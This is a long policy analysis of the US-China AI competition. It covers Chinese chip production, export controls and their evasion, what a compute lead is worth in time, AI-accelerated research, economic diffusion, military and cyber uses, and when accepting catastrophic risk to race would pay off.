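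Huawei has responded by making its processors smaller. Its best chip of 2025 joined two processors of about 665 square millimetres each, and the new one joins two of about 400. If 26 per cent of the larger processors worked, then by the formula about 44 per cent of the smaller ones should. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* cast doubt on whether SMIC's newest process could successfully make data-centre chips, because they are so much larger than phone chips. Epoch's production estimates suggest that was too pessimistic, but Huawei's switch to smaller processors shows that the larger ones were hard to make.

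Even with better yields, SMIC would still have old machines. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print very fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it doesn't ship them to China. SMIC uses an older type and prints in several passes, which costs more and ruins more chips. In 2023, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced a machine for much coarser 28-nanometre chips, but nobody has deployed it. Epoch doesn't expect China to have advanced machines of its own until after 2030, and until then it expects TSMC to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC.

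China is expanding what it can make with the older machines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reported a target of 100,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips, up from fewer than 20,000. A second Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, has reportedly begun 7-nanometre production and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

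Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips, Epoch calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be about 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. A lasting Chinese lead based on chips looks very unlikely this decade unless something interrupts Nvidia's supply. A war or blockade in Taiwan could do so, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips there, though Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor shocks as the United States.

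### How export controls work and leak

In October 2022 the United States introduced broad limits on chip exports to China, requiring a licence for chips above set performance thresholds. Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the thresholds, so officials tightened them a year later. China has since obtained American computing power by buying chips with permission, smuggling them and renting access to them abroad.

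Direct sales resumed after President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from then until May 2026. If all of them were H200s, they would offer slightly more arithmetic power than all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026. Fewer may have been delivered, however. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that early in the year H200 shipments were stuck waiting for regulators while Beijing urged companies to buy Chinese chips.

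Smugglers usually ship servers to a country that can buy them legally, then send them on to China. Epoch estimated that by the end of 2025 they had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Malaysia is one likely route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling.

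Renting chips abroad is simpler, and it was generally legal until November 2026, as Epoch AI notes in its smuggling study. A Chinese company could train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore without bringing them into China. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that rented chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Singh also reports a claim by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

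### The tightening of November 2026

The rental business became a political scandal in 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China and opened an investigation in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him soon afterwards.

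On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on rented chips, which took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at about 750 H100s, counted across linked data centres. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

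Training a frontier model takes far more than 750 H100s. Each chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 750 chips would need more than ten years to do the 10^26 calculations above which the FRONTIER Act would apply. A company could try to hide a larger purchase by splitting it among separate data centres under different names, so the rule makes operators check who ultimately owns their customers.

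Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so some of the effect won't come until 2027. Chinese developers can keep using the chips they already have in China, and the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

The Commerce Department also put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist a few days later. Chris McGuire, who once worked on export controls in government, argued that the listing would have almost no effect because it lacked the designation that extends it to goods made outside the United States. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* said that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that the listing makes officials likely to refuse a licence. If so, Megaspeed could still get weaker foreign-made chips.

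### Do the controls preserve the lead?

Supporters of the controls point out that China's chip deficit is growing. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire put the total computing power of Huawei's output at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei is making more chips each year, but Nvidia's output is growing faster. Kyle Chan testified to a congressional committee in April 2026 that export controls and a lack of capital had together limited Chinese developers' access to computing power.

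Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped both the evasion of export controls and distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures because they would hurt its Chinese competitors.

Critics say controls push China to build its own chip industry. ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia's AI Empire?* reported a warning from Nvidia's Jensen Huang that Huawei "has got China covered" if American companies can't sell there. He had an obvious interest in selling there, but Huawei is gaining customers, and it expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips also help it find and fix faults in its software, which is far less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips even with Huawei's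 engineers present, but it later reportedly used Huawei chips for part of V4's training.

The controls have other drawbacks. China retaliated by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis, the American commerce secretary said the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to restart those exports. The analyst Alvin Graylin told the German broadcaster DW that the chip shortage had made Chinese laboratories "more creative and efficient".

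Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, and American ones can apply them to many more chips, which weakens the efficiency argument. Beijing also wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund to build one in 2014, and it has reportedly told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Selling China more Nvidia chips is therefore unlikely to make it abandon that goal. It would also leave fewer chips for American developers, since CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip supply had begun to limit their growth.

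Export controls probably speed up China's search for substitutes, but in memory and lithography China lacks know-how more than customers or money. The controls widen the gap in computing power for the rest of this decade, but in the 2030s they may leave China with a complete supply chain that the United States can't restrict. Whether they are worthwhile depends mostly on how soon AI becomes decisive.

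### What a sevenfold advantage is worth

The formula used earlier for the cost of regulation also converts an advantage in computing power into time. If the leader has R times as much as the follower, and the amount used to train frontier models grows by a factor g each year, then

lead in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

The American share since 2022 is about seven times the Chinese share. At fivefold yearly growth, China would need a little over 14 months to reach the present American level, about twice the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

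Much of the difference disappears if better training methods spread to both countries. If these methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, the effect is the same as tripling both countries' supply annually. The follower's effective computing power then grows fifteenfold a year, so it makes up a sevenfold disadvantage in less than nine months.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Shared gain in efficiency | Lead from 7 times the compute | Lead from 16 times the compute |
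|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | None | 14.5 months | 20.7 months |
| 5 times | 3 times | 8.6 months | 12.3 months |
| 2.5 times | None | 25.5 months | 36.3 months |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 11.6 months | 16.5 months |

IFP reached a similar result from scores on Epoch's index. It estimated that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would give the US a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation let China recover roughly half of that, leaving a lead of about six and a half months (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*).

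The table also shows that slower growth makes the same advantage last longer. Epoch AI's *AI chips* says the computing power of new chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster for a while, as developers put a larger share of the world's chips into them, but not indefinitely. When their growth slows, a country short of chips will need more time to catch up.

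A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to the size of its largest training run, because companies also use their chips to run existing models, conduct small experiments and provide services unrelated to frontier AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If China had 10 per cent of the world's total and put half of it into one project, that project would have 5 per cent, the low estimate for OpenAI. Beijing could in principle order this, although China's other developers and services would have to share the remaining half. Beijing would also have to make different kinds of chips in different places work together.

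There is no public sign of such a project in China. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* says DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that his company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is much bigger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

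According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre was that size in August 2024, more than two years earlier. The largest site's power has since doubled about every seven months. If that continues, Horinger will have less than 3 per cent of the largest site's power by early 2028, despite Huawei's plans to expand it. Chinese models have stayed much closer to American ones than that, which fits the evidence that their developers learn from American work and train partly on Nvidia chips.

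The gap between American and Chinese models may not yet reflect the full gap in chips. Developers need months to install new chips and train a model on them, and the American share of new computing power rose most in 2025 and 2026. Chinese models could therefore fall further behind in 2027, even if nothing else changes.

### Electricity, researchers and money

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. According to Heffernan, China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. He also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be short of about 49 gigawatts by 2028, and he expects energy to decide the contest. The United States can't match this advantage quickly because power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

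For now China has more electricity than its AI chips can use. By Heffernan's own estimate, the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2026. Cheap power lets Huawei make up for weak chips by linking thousands of them into one system that uses more electricity, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. But if China solved its memory and lithography problems while American data centres were still waiting for grid connections, electricity could help it take the lead and keep it. American companies could then build data centres in countries with spare power, though they would depend on those countries.

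A country can lose skilled researchers more easily than power stations. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists China's many skilled AI engineers among its strengths. Such people can partly make up for a chip shortage, as at Moonshot, but neither side is likely to keep their discoveries to itself for long. A country could also lose its advantage in talent through its own choices, for example if the United States made it harder for foreign researchers to stay.

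The United States has a financial advantage over China in AI. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Heffernan. These figures leave out much of China's state funding, including a national venture fund that King's College London puts at around $138 billion. Planned spending by the largest technology companies is a better measure of what gets built. Goldman Sachs projected that this would be about $764 billion for American companies and $102 billion for Chinese companies in 2026. Revenue also matters, because investors eventually expect it. Epoch found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

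Beijing could close part of this gap by ordering more spending, since a government can find money faster than it can train engineers or build a lithography industry. But that money would buy less in China than in America as long as export controls keep the best chips out. American spending depends on investors' confidence and could fall sharply if AI revenue disappointed them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

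These advantages would matter more if AI took over AI research. A developer could use its best model to write code, design experiments and interpret the results, and so sooner build a better model, which would speed up research further. A developer with a small lead might then widen it, whatever its rivals later copied.

The leading companies say they have begun to automate AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures should be treated with caution because they rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step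 in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

If the tasks Claude led had once taken 26 per cent of research time and now took none, research would go about 35 per cent faster. The real gain is probably smaller, because people still supervise these tasks and many experiments have to wait for chips rather than programmers.

Whether AI progress can sustain itself depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. If a better model speeds up research by 10 per cent, and each gain leads to another half as large, the gains add up to only about 20 per cent. If each gain led to another at least as large, the total would keep growing until something else ran short, such as chips or electricity. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, but the share of work that AI does has been rising quickly.

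Even if AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead measured in months wouldn't automatically grow. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level. In the six months after the leader reaches that level, it does research that would once have taken a year. The follower then reaches the same level and speeds up too, so it also covers that research in six months. The gap in ability has doubled, but the follower is still six months behind.

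The lead in time grows if the follower can't speed up as much, which can happen if it has fewer chips. Automated researchers run on chips, and so do the experiments they design. A developer with seven times as many chips can run more of both, even if its rival has an equally good model. At present this favours American companies. To pull away in the same way, China would have to overcome its chip shortage, or find methods that need far less computing power and keep them secret. Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models would make that secrecy harder.

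A lead that stays the same length could still become more valuable. Six months might be too short to gain much from today's models but long enough if AI could do years of research in that time. Because of this possibility, the Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends extending the American lead and building a data centre whose work outsiders can verify.

The prospect of automated research strengthens the case against rules that would stop American developers from using AI in their own research. A delay just before research sped up would set back their models' abilities more than an equally long delay would now. A rival that stole the weights of an automated researcher would also gain much more than one model, because it could use the stolen system to build the next.

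## Turning AI models into economic and military strength

A lead in AI models makes a country richer or stronger only once people use the models. Suppose the best model makes a firm 10 per cent more productive, an older one makes it 8 per cent more productive, and all firms are the same size. If a fifth of one country's firms use the best model, its output rises by 2 per cent. If two-fifths of another country's firms use the older model, its output rises by 3.2 per cent, so it gains more from AI despite lacking the best model.

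*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, divides the contest between the United States and China into at least five races, including separate ones for adopting AI in the economy and in national security organisations. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* treats diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, as the key measure, partly because the lead on benchmarks changes every month. The leading company does change often, but every leader since 2023 has been American.

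### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed this idea into a theory of how great powers rise. He argues that a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, such as electricity, raises productivity only after many of them have adopted it, which takes decades. The country that spreads it most widely therefore gains the most, whoever invented it. Many politicians assume instead that the country that invents the technology and dominates the new industries around it will pull ahead.

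One of Ding's cases is American industry between about 1870 and 1914, when machine tools, which cut and shape metal, had become precise enough to make interchangeable parts. *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024) argues that the United States used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, although it did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Ding attributes this widespread use to technical institutes and land-grant colleges, which trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, and to common standards for screw threads and other parts.

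Economic historians have other explanations for America's heavy use of machines. American wages were high, so replacing workers with a machine saved more money than in Britain. Manufacturers also had a huge home market for standardised goods. Colleges and standards may have mattered a great deal, but this case alone can't show how much.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) distinguishes a country's capacity to produce breakthroughs from its capacity to spread them through the economy. China has a diffusion deficit because it is much worse at spreading breakthroughs than at producing them. Ding cites an index of access to information technology on which China came 83rd and the United States 16th. To gauge how many universities could train AI engineers, he also counted those with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference.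 China had 29 and the United States 159. This measure is very rough, since one such researcher might teach 20 students or 2,000.

Ding (2023) testified to the Senate that his argument concerned economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. In a review in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner called the theory apolitical. That could be a serious gap, because voters and officials can obstruct a technology even in a country with plenty of engineers. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution noted in The Freedom Frequency that candidates who campaigned against data centres won statewide races in Texas and Ohio in November 2026.

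AI might also spread differently from machine tools. A factory owner in 1900 needed engineers to install new machines, but an AI agent might write the software a firm lacks or tidy up its old records. A shortage of engineers would then matter less and the quality of the best models more. Ding expects AI to spread over decades, and points out that each generation tends to believe it lives at a unique moment in history.

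### The case that China leads in use

In August 2025 China's State Council published AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* says the plan targets at least 70 per cent "penetration" of AI agents and intelligent devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China is meant to be an AI economy and an AI society. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian summary of a Foreign Policy article, says it is unclear what the percentages measure. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could get much of the way to the target just through people replacing their phones.

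Chinese consumers have taken to AI, using it to plan trips, order food and hail rides, according to Fortune (2026). China's big internet platforms make this easy. Alibaba's Qwen assistant, for example, connects to the company's own shopping, payment and travel services, so a user can order a meal or book a flight without leaving the app. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States has a "deployment gap" that building public trust in AI would help to close.

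Low prices help too. The CNAS report *Red Lines* (2026), excerpted in Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), found that Chinese models cost as little as a seventeenth as much as comparable American ones. Low prices also mean that small revenues don't necessarily indicate low use. China's AI companies earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, but if their prices were also a tenth of American ones, their customers would be using as much AI as the American companies' customers.

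China's government particularly emphasizes manufacturing. Within weeks of DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025, more than 20 state-owned industrial companies, including the oil company Sinopec, began adding it to their operations. The robot maker Unitree works with Alibaba and DeepSeek. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000. Better AI might one day control these machines, but most industrial robots repeat fixed movements, so the figures don't measure the use of AI.

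Wang adds that, according to a Stanford survey, 84 per cent of Chinese people are optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Such surveys probably over-represent educated city dwellers in China, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. In October 2026 Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China scholar, said that China was well ahead in bringing AI into the real economy.

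Rudd was less impressed with the economic model behind this. A few weeks earlier, in The Straits Times' *What the West misses when it judges China’s dogged AI pursuit*, he said China's reliance on state-driven investment and exports was becoming unsustainable. Wang himself used to think China was better placed in the long run, but changed his mind over the past year because of its chip shortage, its weak economy and entrepreneurs' fear of the state. Weak demand matters for diffusion because factories gain little from using AI to make more goods if they can't sell them.

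### Why American firms may use AI more deeply

A Foreign Affairs essay in November 2026, which Minval summarised in Russian, rejected Rudd's view. It argued that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments adopted the technology slowly and superficially. Many bought an all-in-one machine with the model already installed, but didn't connect it to the software they used every day. An official can use such a machine to polish a letter, but not to look up a permit or update a case file.

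Small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek had no information systems that could collect and process the necessary data. Many rural clinics still keep patients' records on paper, and electronic records are often incomplete or follow different standards. In the United States, 95 per cent of doctors use electronic records, so hospitals can add AI to a system that already holds the patient's history.

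The essay extended this point to business software. American companies use cloud services, which run software and store data on a provider's computers, more than twice as much as Chinese companies do. The American market for business software is about ten times as large as China's. A small firm with an online accounting service can start using AI when the provider adds it, but a firm that keeps its accounts in a notebook has to digitise them first. China's lower use of business software helps explain why OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that caused great excitement there in early 2026, did not spread to many small businesses. Security flaws also put them off.

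These are good reasons to doubt claims about China's lead, though some of the evidence is old. The essay's cloud ranking dates from 2022, and its comparison of joint research by universities and companies covers 2015 to 2019. Sales figures also exaggerate the software gap if Chinese firms pay less for similar programs. For 2023 and 2024, the essay counted 38 universities in China and 150 in the United States that met the test Ding used. If the two counts used the same method, the American advantage shrank from more than five to one to about four to one.

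The essay also criticised AI Plus because local officials might follow its priorities too literally and divert money from hospitals to vague projects for global cooperation. That example seems far-fetched, but the related worry that state support keeps poor products on the market, which other firms then won't adopt, is easier to believe.

### What the adoption surveys count

Surveys don't settle which country uses AI more, because they measure very different things. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* brings together estimates by Microsoft and the consultancy McKinsey. The user count reported by Fortune came from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, and the figure for Chinese firms reported by OhmyNews came from Baidu, which sells AI agents. Two other surveys asked about organisations. In 2024 the software company SAS surveyed 1,600 managers around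 the world who make decisions about AI or data analysis, and the US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks.

| Source | Date | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 2024 | Managers whose organisations use generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, in CSIS | March 2025 | Survey respondents who use AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
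| Microsoft, in CSIS | November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| CNNIC, in Fortune | December 2025 | People who use generative AI | Over 600 million | – |
| US Census Bureau | Late 2025 | Businesses that used AI in any business function | – | About 17% |
| Baidu, in OhmyNews | 2026 | Firms with AI agents in core work | 81% | – |

CSIS calculates that Microsoft's percentage amounts to about 150 million Chinese users. CNNIC counted four times as many a month later. Microsoft starts from data on its own products and adjusts for differences between countries, which is difficult for China, where most people use Chinese apps on their phones. CNNIC surveys residents as young as six and may count someone who has tried a chatbot a few times as a user. Either method could mislead, and which country appears to have the higher rate of use depends on the method chosen.

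The figures for firms are also hard to compare. When the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, about 10 per cent said yes. When it changed the question to cover any business function, the share rose almost immediately to about 17 per cent. Baidu's figure of 81 per cent can't apply to all Chinese firms, because China has tens of millions of small businesses and few of them can have agents running their core work.

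The SAS survey allows the fairest comparison of organisations because managers in both countries answered the same question. It found that 24 per cent of American organisations had fully implemented generative AI, compared with 19 per cent of Chinese ones. This fits the rest of the evidence. China has more users, but American organisations probably build AI more deeply into their work. However, SAS surveyed people already responsible for AI or data, and did so before DeepSeek R1 was released. No survey of firms is good enough to confirm that either country is well ahead.

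Rules for every user of AI, such as Colorado's original AI Act, could therefore hurt America's economy more than safety tests for frontier developers would. Clear rules about who pays when a system causes harm could help the economy, because hospitals might then buy systems they now consider too risky.

### What an army needs besides a model

Armies face the same problem as hospitals, with stricter secrecy requirements. Almost any army can download a capable Chinese open-weight model for free. It then has to get computers that can run the model on secure networks, and connect the model to intelligence reports, maps and supply records. Officers need training to know when to distrust its answers, and commanders need a doctrine that specifies which decisions the model may influence and who is responsible for its mistakes.

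Published contracts give a partial view of what China's armed forces are buying. CSET examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. *Red Lines* cites CSET's finding that about 70 per cent of the winners were companies and institutions outside the established state arms industry. China's military can therefore draw on the country's commercial technology sector. But the notices exclude secret contracts, most of them predate DeepSeek R1, and a signed contract doesn't prove that the product works.

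Reuters found a dozen tenders from 2025 in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's language model, Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco also displayed a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support missions by itself. Tenders and trade-fair displays indicate what an army wants, but soldiers may not get it for years. According to Huxiu's extracts from *Red Lines*, the Chinese military increasingly uses models from Alibaba and DeepSeek for work such as intelligence analysis.

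*Red Lines* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped American forces identify targets in their 2026 operations against Iran, where they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It presents this as proof that AI can quickly become an operational advantage. But American planners had presumably identified many of these targets long before, so the total doesn't show how much Claude added.

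American procurement has its own difficulties. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By February 2026 it was in open dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse its government in this way. American forces still have more combat experience to learn from, because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

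CNAS thinks AI is currently most useful for analysis before and after fighting, such as combining intelligence from many sources, ranking targets, tracking supplies and assessing damage. Staff officers can wait a minute for this analysis, but large models are too slow to guide a missile. They also need more power than most weapons can supply, and they work poorly when signals are jammed or sensors are damaged. Smaller models distilled from large ones could solve some of these problems. CNAS believes that small versions of Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models could in theory run on the kind of hardware American forces already use in combat.

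### Whether a lead of months matters in war

A military that is slow to adopt new models can waste a technical lead. Suppose an American developer finishes a model seven months before a Chinese rival matches it. If the American army takes 18 months to put the model into service and the Chinese army takes 12 months with its own, American soldiers get the capability only one month earlier. If the Chinese army needs only ten months, its soldiers get it first. In this example, a rule that delayed American developers by a month would matter less than a six-month delay in military purchasing.

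A lead of months in AI models may also disappear before there is a war to use it in, whereas an advantage in ships and aircraft lasts through many crises because militaries keep them for decades. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in a 2019 study that modern weapons are so complex that even a country with stolen designs struggles to copy them. Their argument applies much more to a whole military system, with its sensors, software and trained crews, than to a model, which a thief can copy exactly.

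Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, doubts that a lead in AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, since a large army with nuclear weapons could still resist a country with better AI. His view is reasonable for systems like today's. It would be weaker if AI let a country do years of military research in months, or find a rival's hidden nuclear submarines and so threaten the rival's ability to retaliate.

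### Cyber operations

This view is harder to defend for cyber operations, because attackers don't need factories or new weapons. A government that gets a better hacking model can run thousands of copies of it the same week to search for unknown flaws in power stations, banks or military networks. Even a short lead may give it enough time to break in.

Chinese models could already help with parts of a cyberattack when CNAS tested them on public benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 and two other Chinese models handled simple tasks in CyBench, a set of security exercises, but needed human guidance on complicated ones, some of which OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete by itself. Kimi K3 has since narrowed the gap, though British and American testers still found it well behind the best American models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicted that China would have a model as good as Claude Mythos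 Preview within months. If its developer published the weights, criminals could use it too, and American companies could not monitor their use or cut them off.

A few months' lead can be very valuable to cyber defenders. Anthropic first gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The Hindustan Times opinion column *The Jensen Huang Panic* called it crucial for defenders to have the latest tools before hackers do.

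How much defenders gain depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a common program and its maker issues a fix the same day. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers install the fix each month, fewer than 1 per cent are still exposed after seven months. If half install it every six months, about 45 per cent are still exposed after the same seven months. Hospitals and water companies, which often run old equipment that they can't easily switch off, are closer to the slower rate. They may even be worse off at first, because attackers can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was.

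An attacker with the better model would have an opportunity of similar length. Past cyber attacks suggest that this opportunity could matter most at the start of a war. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of the American company Viasat, including the Ukrainian military. The attack disrupted communications, but Ukraine found other ways to communicate and kept fighting.

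Governments can also gain this kind of access without a lead in AI. In 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. A better model might have found a way in within days, but the group evidently got in through patience. The side with the better model could also use it to look for such intruders and undo some of its rival's earlier work.

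David Sacks put America's lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In cyber security he has a point, but the effect of a delay depends on whether it holds up a model's release or its development. If a law delayed a model's public release by two months while defenders used it, they would have two more months to fix weaknesses before most attackers could use or copy the model. If the law instead paused American development for two months while Chinese developers kept working, defenders would lose two months of their head start. Officials would also have to keep their own hackers from using an early-access programme meant for defenders, because a rival that feared an attack on its command networks might strike first.

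## What an advantage is worth if it carries a risk of catastrophe

Critics of the regulation argument can grant that a lead of a few months is worth something, for example in cyber security, and still think it isn't worth the risk. If a country accepts some chance of catastrophe every year to gain or hold its lead, they argue, a catastrophe will probably end that lead sooner or later.

### How long a risky lead can last

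Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is h, it never changes, and nothing else can end the lead. The chance that the lead survives for t years is then

survival = (1 − h)^t

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Years until the chance of survival falls to half | Chance that the lead lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 34 | 36% |
| 5% | About 13.5 | 8% |
| 10% | About 6.6 | 0.5% |

A government that expects its lead to shape the rest of the century has to believe that the yearly risk of catastrophe is tiny or will soon fall.

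The formula matters much less for a short lead. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within seven months is about 3 per cent, so rivals would almost certainly catch up before one happened. The objection to taking such a risk is that it might do permanent damage for the sake of a brief lead. Abiri argues, for instance, that deregulation would help erode the safeguards that once confined biological weapons to a handful of state laboratories. Instructions for making such a weapon would remain dangerous long after the country that let them spread had lost its lead.

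The reply is also weaker than it seems, because a contained disaster might leave the leader unharmed or hurt its rivals more. If half of all catastrophes left the lead intact, a 5 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe would mean only a 2.5 per cent yearly risk of losing the lead, and the lead's half-life would rise from 13.5 years to 27.

The risk may also be brief. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which grow the longer a dangerous situation lasts, from step risks, which people run once, when moving from one situation to another. If the risk were 5 per cent in the first year and halved each year after, the lead would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect the danger to return. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as the best humans in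 every cognitive field. A later system might behave badly even if the first AGI behaved well. A government might also prevent misuse for years and then fail when the technology or the people in charge changed.

The formula applies to an American lead as much as to a Chinese one, so any country in the lead has a reason to reduce the risk.

### When racing would still pay

To decide whether to race, a country has to compare the risks with and without racing. Suppose that if the United States shows restraint, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, and if there is no catastrophe, the United States has a 60 per cent chance of leading. Racing raises the chance of leading to 80 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 15 per cent. Count leading as worth 1, catastrophe as 0, and living under a rival's lead as r. The expected values are

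restraint = 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4r) = 0.57 + 0.38r

racing = 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2r) = 0.68 + 0.17r

Racing comes out ahead only if r is less than about 0.52. In other words, losing to the rival would have to be nearly half as bad as a catastrophe. These inputs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Change to the example | Racing pays if a rival's lead is worth less than |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.52 |
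| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe to only 10% | 0.75 |
| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe to 25% | 0.13 |
| Both risks are a tenth as large (0.5% and 1.5%) | 0.95 |
| Racing raises the chance of leading to only 70% | 0.20 |
| The rival races anyway, so restraint still carries a 12% risk | 0.84 |

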